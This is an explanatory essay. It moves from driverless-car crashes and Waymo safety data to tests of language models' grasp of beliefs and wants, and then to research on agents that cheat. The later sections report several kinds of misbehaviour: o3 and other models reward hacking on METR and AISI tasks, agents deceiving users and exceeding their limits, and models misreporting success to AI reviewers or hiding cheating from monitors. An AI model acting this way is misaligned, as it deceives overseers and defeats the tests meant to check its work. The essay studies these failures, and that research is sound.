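Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what. Such a driver could also have inferred that the pedestrian was probably underneath the car, because she had been in front of it, there was a bump, and she was no longer visible. This inference requires knowing that people go on existing when they are out of sight, but very little about what they want. Better classification would not have helped, because Cruise's software responded in the same way to a collision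 with anything that was not a vehicle.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the woman survived. The Nissan's driver fled. Police considered that driver most at fault, but also cited the woman for a traffic violation. By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging, but the staff who met regulators that day did not mention it. They played a video, or tried to, and left officials to notice the dragging for themselves, although poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone meant to deceive the regulators. California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later, and Koopman (2024) records that many of the company's leaders lost their jobs and that it cut 24% of its workforce.

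### Waymo's safety record

Two crashes are weak evidence of how often driverless cars hurt people. The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026.

| Crashes | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
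|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crashes with injuries | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Cyclist crashes with injuries | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Motorcycle crashes with injuries | 8 | 43 | −82% |
| Any injury, per million miles | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death, per million miles | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's figures come from its mandatory crash reports to the federal government and include crashes that were somebody else's fault. The human figures come from police records for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo adjusts the human figures to give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that increase, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would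 still be about three-quarters lower.

Waymo concedes that no perfect comparison with human drivers exists. The share of crashes that go unreported may vary between cities, and the human figures leave out freeways. The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo stands to gain from a favorable result, but it lists the individual crash reports so that other researchers can repeat the analysis. These problems could change the size of the gap but are unlikely to remove it. For the gap in pedestrian crashes to disappear, the human figure would have to be about 13 times too high.

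The statistics cover only crashes in which something touched a Waymo car in traffic, so they leave out cases where a car blocks a junction and delays an ambulance.

### Remote staff and dark traffic lights

In November 2025, a delivery driver was unloading a heavy nine-foot pallet outside Rodney Brooks's house on a steep, narrow street in San Francisco. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past the truck. Brooks feared that it would hit the pallet and injure the driver, so he walked toward it until it backed up. It tried twice more, and he made it back up each time. Finally it turned and left uphill. Brooks assumes a remote worker had told it to. He thinks any human driver would have worked out what was happening and turned around.

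Three times, the car avoided hitting Brooks. But when Brooks was trying to tell it to go away, it seems to have treated him as an obstacle that might move, much as Baxter would have treated a trainer's outstretched arm. Brooks writes that bystanders can't communicate with these cars as they do with human drivers.

Brooks counts three groups of people who keep the service running. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote staff look at images from a car's cameras and give it instructions, such as ignoring a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers earn around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. The companies do not publish how often their cars need remote advice, though Brooks says people believe it happens every few miles.

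On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and stationary Waymos blocked many busy junctions. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a stop sign. Waymo said its cars are designed to do this and got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm the decision. So many requests came at once that the responses were delayed. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. Brooks takes this to mean that the company will remove a safety check because it had too few people to support it.

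The cars asked a person when unsure, which is roughly the policy that the off-switch game supports. But in the game, a robot that does nothing causes no loss, and the person is always there to answer. A car that waits at a junction holds up everyone behind it, and a thousand cars may need an answer in the same hour. Even stopping is safe only in the right place, and a Cruise car dragged a woman along the street while moving to a safer place to stop.

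### Why a thin model was often enough

On the road, almost all pedestrians want above all not to be hit by a car, so engineers can build that into the software as a fixed rule and the car never has to work it out. A household robot can't rely on such a rule, because it can't work out from general facts about tables that a particular woman cares about the jigsaw on hers.

Roads also make people easier to predict. Lanes, signals and crossings show everyone where to go, and pedestrians mostly watch for cars and keep out of their way. The companies narrow the task further by choosing where their cars drive. Uber's software worked only on routes the company had already mapped. Waymo began mostly in cities with little snow, and Brooks reports that it pulled back from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

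Remote staff probably contribute little to Waymo's low number of injured pedestrians, because they give a car general instructions but do not steer it, and a collision can develop in two seconds. Their judgement matters more when a car encounters something its designers did not foresee, and nobody outside the company can say how well the cars would handle those situations without their help.

Within these limits, a model of human movement has therefore been enough for driverless cars to injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. Waymo does not say how its software represents people, so its model may be richer than Uber's was, but its record does not require the cars to know what anybody wants beyond not being hit. Neither crash happened because a car misjudged what a person wanted. Uber's software did not keep a record of where a woman had just been, and Cruise's did not work out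 where a woman had gone. The case for a fuller understanding comes from the encounter on the hill outside Brooks's house, where the car needed to recognize that a man walking toward it wanted it to leave and had a good reason.

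## Language models tested on what people believe and value

A language model that read an account of the Waymo on the hill would probably explain at once that the man wanted the car to go away and feared for the delivery driver. It would have learned to do this mainly by predicting text.

### How predicting text could teach a model about wants

During training, a language model gives a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token). A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next.

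Suppose a story says that Maya hid her brother's present in the wardrobe, and that their father moved it to the cupboard while she was at school. The story continues, "Maya came home, wanted to wrap the present before her brother saw it, and went straight to the", and the next word is "wardrobe". During training, a model's penalty is about 0.1 if it gave that word a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gave it 0.1. The present is really in the cupboard, which is also the place the story mentioned last, so a model that tracks only the facts or the latest words will do badly. It will do better if something inside it tracks what Maya wants and where she thinks the present is. What people do and say in a text depends constantly on their wants and beliefs, so training on billions of passages should favour a model that tracks them.

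But the penalty does not depend on how the model reached its prediction. Characters in stories about hidden objects usually look in the wrong place, so a model could learn the plot without representing Maya at all. Premack and Woodruff had the same worry about the chimpanzee Sarah, who might only have been completing a familiar sequence. The penalty also does not depend on whether a character's aims are good. A model needs to track a poisoner's aims as closely as a nurse's to predict what each will do next.

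### False-belief tests and SimpleToM

Psychologists test whether children keep track of beliefs by telling them a story in which a character is mistaken, then asking what the character thinks or will do. Michal Kosinski (2024) gave such false-belief tasks to eleven language models. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that no model could have memorised them. Each task also included three matching stories in which the character was not mistaken, plus reversed copies of all four stories. To solve a task, a model had to get all eight stories right. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares to the performance of six-year-olds.

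The extra stories greatly lowered GPT-3.5's score. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that in an early version of the study, which lacked these stories, the model scored 93%, similar to a nine-year-old. Under the stricter scoring, it solved 20%.

Tomer Ullman (2023) had shown why such controls were necessary. In one standard task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and so expects it to contain chocolate. Ullman made small changes that removed the person's mistake, such as making the bag transparent, but GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person expected chocolate.

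James Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched them on false beliefs and did better on irony, though its training data probably included many similar items. It did badly at recognising a faux pas, in which a speaker says something hurtful without realising it. But when the researchers asked whether the speaker more likely knew or did not know, GPT-4 did very well. It had apparently made the inference without committing to it.

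A model may also identify what somebody believes and then fail to use that information. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories for *SimpleToM* with the help of language models and human checkers. In one, Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till. They asked models whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or complain, and, once she has paid, whether paying was reasonable. Guessing would give 50% on each question. They later tested newer models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.

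| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Scores far below 50% mean that a model is making a consistent error. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, even when the researchers told it to think step by step. The word "reasonable" may have misled some models, since buying mouldy crisps turns out badly. The question about what Mary will do can't be misread in that way, and most models did much worse on it than on the question about what she knows.

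Gu and colleagues reminded models what Mary knew by putting each model's own answer about her knowledge back into the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score then rose to 96.9% on behaviour and 84.1% on judgement. This resembles the way the psychopathic prisoners took another person's viewpoint only when asked. But the same reminder raised GPT-4o's score on judgement only to 42.2%. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found the gap in smaller models too. Llama-3.1-8B identified what the person knew in 99.4% of the stories but predicted the behaviour in only 28.9%. A reminder raised the score for predicting behaviour to 63.2%. They warn that such a gain does not prove the model already had all the knowledge it needed.

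### Newer models

People who know where an object is tend to overestimate the chance that somebody who doesn't know will look there. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested OpenAI's models for this bias in 1,350 trials. GPT-5 put almost all the probability on the place where the character believed the object was. GPT-4o gave that place 43% in one condition and about 77% in others.

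Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, made models act on their understanding of belief. A model might have to get Liam to believe that Ava is in the break room when she is somewhere else. It could move objects and send people in and out of rooms, but it could not persuade anyone by talking. The researchers also gave each model a story in which the goal had already been achieved and asked who believed what. These are the results for the 440 goals that involved a false belief.

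| Model | Answered every question correctly | Brought the beliefs about |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

GPT-5 was the only model to beat the 40 human participants, though its results varied more than theirs across settings such as a hotel or a hospital. In this task, the gap between answering questions about beliefs and acting on them had disappeared for GPT-5. But the characters always went where the model sent them, and the goals concerned only beliefs, not desires or intentions.

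*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes literal theory of mind, predicting what others think or do, from functional theory of mind, adapting one's own behaviour to those predictions. The gap between the two reappears in harder settings. On the hard tasks in *EnactToM* (2026), a test for agents that act in an environment, Gemini-Pro scored 63.3% on the literal measure and 6.7% on the functional one. On the standard tasks, it scored 27.5% on the literal measure and 39.2% on the functional one. The functional tasks presumably also require planning, so a model could fail them without misunderstanding anyone.

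Even the models of late 2026 have difficulty with beliefs about beliefs. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a question such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" may be easier than it sounds. If all four watched somebody move the cake, and knew that the others were watching, that one event is enough to answer it. The paper reports that only 2.5% of 120 questions of this depth from an older test needed a separate event for each layer, and it presents new stories in which every question does.

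GPT-6 Sol answered 92% of questions correctly with one layer of belief, 62% with two and 32.5% with four. Average accuracy across four leading models fell from 73.5% with one layer to 20% with four. People answered only 33.3% correctly overall and about 9% at the two deepest levels, but unlike the models, they could not reread the stories. In another test, the model only had to list who saw what in the story and who knew about it, and an ordinary program then looked up the answers. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy rose to 76% with four layers and 90% with five, so it could evidently extract most of the relevant facts but made mistakes when combining them. Few household requests need four layers, but planning a surprise party needs two.

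Most of this research concerns beliefs. *Jev-ToM* (2026) groups test items by the ability they measure, and has 4,178 on beliefs but only 1,309 on goals, desires and intentions. On the second group, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 76.2% and GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, scored 74.4%. This small improvement is hard to reconcile with the other results. Perhaps some items are ambiguous, or perhaps short questions about wants don't test the difficult part of understanding them.

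### Beliefs inside the model

Researchers cannot tell from correct answers alone how a model reached them, so some examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. Wentao Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the activations of small language models reading short stories. The classifiers could identify what a character believed separately from what was true. When the researchers altered these activations, the models' performance on questions about belief changed sharply.

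Nikhil Prakash and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism in a larger model, Llama 3 70B. In their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model attaches something like a number tag to each character, container and drink, based on the order in which they appear. When asked what Bob believes is in the bottle, the model uses the tags for Bob and the bottle to find the drink's tag, then uses that tag to retrieve the drink. If the story adds that Carla could see Bob, another tag links them, so the model can update Carla's beliefs with what Bob did.

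This is good evidence against the idea that such models only complete familiar plots, because it shows that a model can store a belief as belonging to a particular character. But the stories were very simple, and beliefs about drinks in containers are very different from wants. You et al. also found a mechanism behind some failures. When a model gets a nested question wrong, it has often retrieved the evidence for a question with fewer layers. The experiments do not address Searle's question of whether any of these internal states means anything to the model.

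### Whether a model's own beliefs predict what it does

Dennett and Stalnaker would look at behaviour and ask whether attributing beliefs to the model itself helps predict what it will do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) is the most systematic test of this. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, they gave the model sixteen separate prompts. One asked for a probability, two for a rating, and thirteen for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to test the patient.

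Smolin and Wilder supposed that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, stood for the model's degree of belief in each case. They estimated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For a decision, their formula was

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of *z*)

where α and β depend on the prompt. Suppose the prompt tells the model to order a test if the chance of disease is above 10%. With β at 4, and α set so that the model is evenly divided when *z* is 0.10, a model that believes the chance is 20% will order the test 96% of the time. If it believes the chance is 5%, it will do so 5% of the time. A model without any consistent belief would not fit such a pattern, because its answer to one prompt would reveal little about its answer to the next.

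For the most capable models, the inferred belief ranked the remaining answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models did much worse. Using two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the results. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. The strongest models also treated equivalent prompts alike. For instance, a threshold of one third should lead to the same decisions as a bet that pays two to one. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to act when the prompt described a bet.

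These results are evidence against the worry that a language model's apparent beliefs change whenever somebody rewords a request, at least for strong models and one-off decisions. They are much less informative about desire, because in twelve of the thirteen decisions the prompt set the threshold, the costs or the payoffs. The model was therefore working with preferences it had just been given. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether good prediction amounts to real belief.

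They also found that a model's belief can be specific to one conversation. They had two models reason about a case several times and, after each stretch of reasoning, asked repeatedly for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which stretch of reasoning came before. Two copies of the same assistant could therefore read the same message from a user and form different beliefs about it.

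### Knowing what was meant and caring about it

In *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (Quanta Magazine, 2022), Melanie Mitchell describes a programmer who wanted his Roomba to stop bumping into the furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised hits on the front bumper, and the Roomba started driving backwards.

Many warnings about superintelligence describe the same kind of failure on a larger scale. For example, a machine that has to make people happy might put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, called such stories incoherent. He argued that a machine clever enough to be unstoppable would know that its reasoning can go wrong. If its programmers protested that they had not meant the drip, it would treat the protest as evidence of a mistake. He thought the stories make sense only if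 the machine regards its conclusions as infallible, which no intelligent system could do. Hibbard had objected in 2006 to a similar story, in which a machine fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. He found it absurd that a machine able to control a galaxy could not tell a smiley from a human face.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he counted the ability to interpret what a speaker means as part of intelligence. Mitchell doubted that a machine could surpass people at everything while lacking common sense and needing people to insert its goals. She wrote that human intelligence is closely tied to goals, values and social surroundings.

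Rob Bensinger had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in 2013 with the phrase "the genie knows, but doesn't care", which became well known. He argued that a superintelligent machine would understand a wish better than the person who made it, but would act on that understanding only if its programmers had already made it care about what people mean. They could not leave this for the machine to work out once it was wise, because they have to write its first goals before then. Bostrom made the same point in *Superintelligence*. A machine whose final goal is happiness as defined in its code may realise that the programmers meant something else, and may use this knowledge to pretend that it shares their aim.

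Suppose the programmer of the backward-driving Roomba adds a language model that can explain exactly what he wanted. If the reward still depends only on speed and the front bumper, the Roomba will keep driving backwards, even though it can explain why this annoys him. Loosemore's argument fails here because it treats a difference in goals as an error in reasoning. The programmer's complaint is excellent evidence that the Roomba is not doing what he meant, but not that reversing earns less reward.

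Loosemore complained that Bensinger had missed his point, which was that a machine this wrong about happiness would also be wrong about other subtle matters, including people's attempts to unplug it. But Bensinger's machine understands the word "happiness" perfectly well and pursues something else. Mitchell's doubt is harder to dismiss because it concerns how minds come to have goals. Still, her evidence comes from humans, some of whom understand others well and exploit them.

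Loosemore's argument would apply to a different design, one whose goal is to do what people mean. Such a machine would have good reason to take a protest seriously, much as the robot in the off-switch game does. So the dispute is about whether anyone can give a machine that goal.

### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

Matthew Barnett reopened the dispute in 2023, after GPT-4 appeared. He accepted that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had never said a superintelligence would fail to understand people, but he distinguished understanding human values from being able to specify them. A machine's understanding of those values might be of no use to anybody, because the machine could lie or stay silent. Specifying them means having something that people can consult openly and that reliably distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones.

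Barnett argued that researchers at MIRI had expected this to be hard as well. In a 2017 talk, Soares described a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse sets an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. The broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Soares called this pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. In a 2016 paper, he had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy.

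Barnett claimed that GPT-4 could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and that it generally did what users meant rather than what they literally said. He did not claim that it cared about human values or that the problem of specifying them was completely solved. He concluded that one of the two things MIRI had thought difficult was turning out to be easier than expected, and that MIRI's researchers should become more optimistic.

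For example, suppose the program that divided the valley's water had sent GPT-4 a description of each plan and a prompt to predict whether people would accept it. GPT-4 would surely have predicted that people would object to cutting off the households. It would probably have predicted that they would object to draining the marsh too, although nobody had written a rule about marshes.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the complexity of human values matters because it is far harder to get something complicated into a machine's preferences than into its predictions. He also thought that a model of how people talk about morality was the wrong thing to put in charge of a superintelligence. He would want the superintelligence to value things like having a low impact on the world, which he said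 are missing from the training text because they don't come up in everyday life. Another participant disagreed, saying that people do write about such ideas.

Soares has long held that the problem is mostly how to direct a powerful mind at any chosen goal, and much less which goal to choose. Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected machines to become so good with language so early. But he compared consulting GPT-4 to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good. It is easy to program a machine to do this, and the stranger may give sensible answers, but nobody thinks it makes a superintelligence safe. Somebody objected that a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the situation, while a language model could be part of the machine and have access to the same knowledge.

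Barnett is right that people can now tell a machine what they want in ordinary language, and it will usually interpret them sensibly. This was not possible in 2013, and it removes the difficulty that the broom illustrated, at least for everyday tasks. It matters more than Bensinger's comparison suggests, because designers who want a machine to care about human values now have a usable description of those values to aim at.

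But a description good enough for answering questions may not be good enough for a powerful planner to maximise. Suppose a language model wrongly approves one harmful plan in every 100,000 plans it rates. A person who asks it about a few plans a day will probably never notice. A planner that submits a million plans can expect about ten harmful ones to pass, and if it chooses the plan with the highest rating, it may well choose one of those. Using the model's ratings would give the valley's program a much better objective than before, but still an incomplete one.

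Since 2023 the two sides have moved closer on whether human values can be specified to a machine, but not on whether a machine can be made to care about them. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that conveying human values to a computer has gone from impossible to possible, and that people should re-examine every older argument that assumed otherwise. It adds that showing a problem is tractable does not solve it. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that designers could in principle build a machine that wants to do what people mean, without listing every human preference. But they consider this a pipe dream with current methods, which train a system without giving anyone precise control over what it ends up wanting. They also argue that good behaviour today is weak evidence of how a much more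 capable system would behave, because it would have many more options.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he observes that evolution could not have made our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. Language models learn what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean before developers start to shape their behaviour, so these concepts could become part of the models' goals. He also thinks a safe machine needs to follow instructions and reject any chance to seize control, but does not need exactly the right long-term goals, and he expects this standard to leave more room for error. Even so, he shares the alarm about relying on machines that are cleverer than people and may have strange motives.

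The timing Carlsmith describes differs from the situation Bensinger described, in which programmers had to fix a machine's goals before it understood anything. This difference makes it more likely that training can produce a machine that cares about what people mean. It does not show that any existing model does, because the same training that taught the model what Maya wants would have taught it equally well what a thief wants with her present.

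## AI agents that act against intentions they can state

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a video game about boat races. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI rewarded the program for points, assuming that a program that scored well would also race well. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. Its boat circled there, on fire and colliding with other boats, and never finished the race. The program still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

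This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of a task without doing what the task's author wanted. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, pointed out in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that the CoastRunners program had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played. The program therefore could not have known that it was doing anything wrong.

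Language models can also get stuck when nobody tells them the goal. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave several models a boat race on a small grid. The models could see the grid and knew the available moves, but not the goal. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares to collect points, noted in its reasoning that it had been doing so, and carried on. Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out that it should do laps and collected more points (24.1 against 9.4), so GPT-5-mini's loop looks more like poor play than cunning. In another game, the same Qwen model walked onto a square that shut it down. This counted as safe behaviour, but the model had mistaken the square for something to collect.

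### What o3 said about its own plans

METR had found a different kind of failure in newer models. It gave them automatically scored programming and AI research tasks, after trying the tasks on people to make sure the instructions were clear. Some models exploited faults in the scoring or the set-up instead of solving the problem. METR's impression was that o3, which OpenAI released in 2025, did this much more often than earlier models.

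After o3 produced a plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. On this task, then, o3 could distinguish what the user wanted from what would score well, which the CoastRunners program could not do.

o3 cheated much more often on some tasks than on others. METR detected cheating in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to get around and may have prompted it to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

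METR then tried to make its intentions clear. On one task, it added different statements to the instructions, ran o3 20 times with each, and counted how often the first response included a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR told o3 that the work would help scientists do research with real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, but even 48% is high for a model that can state that the user would object.

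On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably answered that its actions had matched the user's intentions, so it did not always identify its actions as cheating. METR admits that the story about the scientists was contrived and that o3 could probably detect this. METR also counted some doubtful cases as cheating, such as runs in which o3 looked for answers that did not exist. But its detection methods missed some cheating, so its rates may well be too low.

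People who tried the same tasks had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. The comparison is not quite fair, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late. But it shows that a person can know they are being tested, want a high score and still do what the test's author intended.

### Cheating in 2026

A year later, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) showed the same problem in models other than o3 and in tasks other than programming. The paper introduced eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users did not intend. In one, a sales assistant was short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and had no more valid sales to record. Every model in the study cheated in most of the settings. Grok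 4 cheated most often, and two Claude models cheated least.

They also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first by rewarding it for solving problems through reasoning. Much of this training used mathematics and coding problems. The second model always cheated more, by between 32% and 170%. Averaged across the pairs, the increase was about 300% in coding tasks and 43% in the others. One reason for the increase is that some of the earlier models were too weak to get far enough to cheat. But the increase also fits METR's explanation that models learn to cheat during training because cheating is rewarded there. METR's tests don't reward a model for a high score, so if o3 pursued the score, it already had that tendency before the test.

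*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, describes tests in which models must break into simulated computer systems while staying within set rules. All the models tried to break the rules at least sometimes. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others.

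AISI also asked the models what they had done. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often called it allowed. AISI thinks this may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. In many runs, the models' written reasoning did not discuss the cheating. In others, a model explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In its *Progress Report* (2026), it reports that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Its running catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against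 the user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. The catalogue collects only bad cases, so it cannot show how common such behaviour is. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the scorer for their test worked, not to steal its answers.

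Deception makes these failures harder to catch than o3's. With OpenAI's help, METR examined a sample of o3's private reasoning and found that it closely matched what the model had openly described. By contrast, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models whose accounts of their work convince AI reviewers that they have succeeded when they have not. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was specifically told to look for that kind of cheating.

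### Why a model might do what it says the user does not want

The simplest explanation is that the model knows what the user wants and does not care, like Bensinger's genie. This explains why o3 answered no ten times, and why the models that considered whether they would be cheating cheated anyway. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers, gives a reason to expect this in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He argues that current training produces models that want high scores and will increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them.

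According to the action-based theory of desire, a model cares about the user's aim to the extent that it is disposed to bring that aim about. By that standard, "does not care" is too strong for most of what these models do. METR found no cheating in 99.3% of o3's HCAST runs. It is more accurate to say that o3 gave some weight to what the user wanted and, on certain tasks, more weight to the score.

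Another explanation is that when a model chooses its actions, it makes little use of the knowledge it expresses when asked. In SimpleToM, Gu and colleagues found a similar gap between what models said a person knew and what they predicted the person would do. METR asked o3 about the user's intention after the model had made its plan, so the question itself may have prompted the model to use that knowledge. The many AISI runs in which models cheated without discussing it also fit this explanation.

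Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, offer evidence from models' internal activity. They had a model write 1,774 short stories about everyday tasks, some going well and some badly, with no cheating in any of them. They averaged the model's internal activity for each kind of story and subtracted one average from the other. They used the difference to measure how badly a task seemed to be going, and could also add it to the model's activity, or subtract it, while the model worked.

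They then gave the model Qwen3.6-27B programming tasks that nobody could solve honestly because the tests contradicted each other, and the right response was to report this. In runs where Qwen cheated, the measure typically rose over the ten turns before it cheated and fell afterwards. On one task, Qwen cheated 97% of the time. Subtracting a moderate amount of the pattern cut this to 39%, and Qwen kept trying honest solutions for longer. On another task, adding the pattern raised cheating from 41% to 87%. With these moderate changes, Qwen still recognised that the tests were impossible to pass.

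So something other than Qwen's understanding of the task helped determine whether it cheated, but this does not show that its understanding had no effect on its actions. A clerk who falsifies the accounts only in bad months knows all year that it is wrong, but cares more about the rule when it is easy to follow. The moderate change was also about ten times the size of the natural rise before a cheat. A still larger subtraction ended the cheating, but only by making Qwen report that failed tests had passed. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the measure was high in failing runs whether or not the model cheated.

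METR raises a further possibility, that models take some tests for a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. This is most plausible in cybersecurity, where the task is to break into something. It would explain why models often told AISI that their cheating was allowed. It is also consistent with o3's answers, because METR asked about the user's intention, not about the rules. A footballer who commits a deliberate foul knows that the referee disapproves, but may still regard the foul as part of the game. This explanation is harder to reconcile with o3's response to instructions not to cheat, because in a game such an instruction would be one of the rules.

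### Telling the explanations apart

If a model has the knowledge but does not use it, a reminder should help. Researchers could ask the model what the user wants before it starts, and keep its answer in its context while it works. A similar reminder greatly improved one model's predictions in SimpleToM. METR's instructions not to cheat were also a kind of reminder. They failed, which is evidence against this explanation for o3, though METR tried them on only one task. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that explicitly banning particular exploits substantially reduced cheating but did not end it.

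A model that thinks its task is a game should behave better when it believes the work is real. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) gives some support to this. It discusses models that often "metagame", roughly meaning that they reason about how somebody is testing or scoring them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, and their beliefs about a test's purpose helped explain the difference. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave well only when watched. The result concerns warnings, and it is unclear how far it extends to other kinds of cheating.

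If a model knows what the user wants but is trying to get a high score, its behavior should change with the risk of getting caught. There is evidence that penalties for cheating sometimes teach models to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. This only weakly supports the idea that models respond to that risk, because training that punishes only the cheating a monitor detects will leave the undetected kind, even if the model has never considered the monitor. A better experiment would keep the model's training the same and change only what it believes about who will check its work.

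The most direct way to test whether a model's knowledge of the user's intention affects its decisions would be to find the internal state that represents that intention and change it while the model decides what to do. If the model then cheated more or less often, that knowledge would evidently be playing a part. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues changed a different state. Work of this kind is becoming more important because models are writing down less of their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026), who studies what happens inside models at Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. He also notes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

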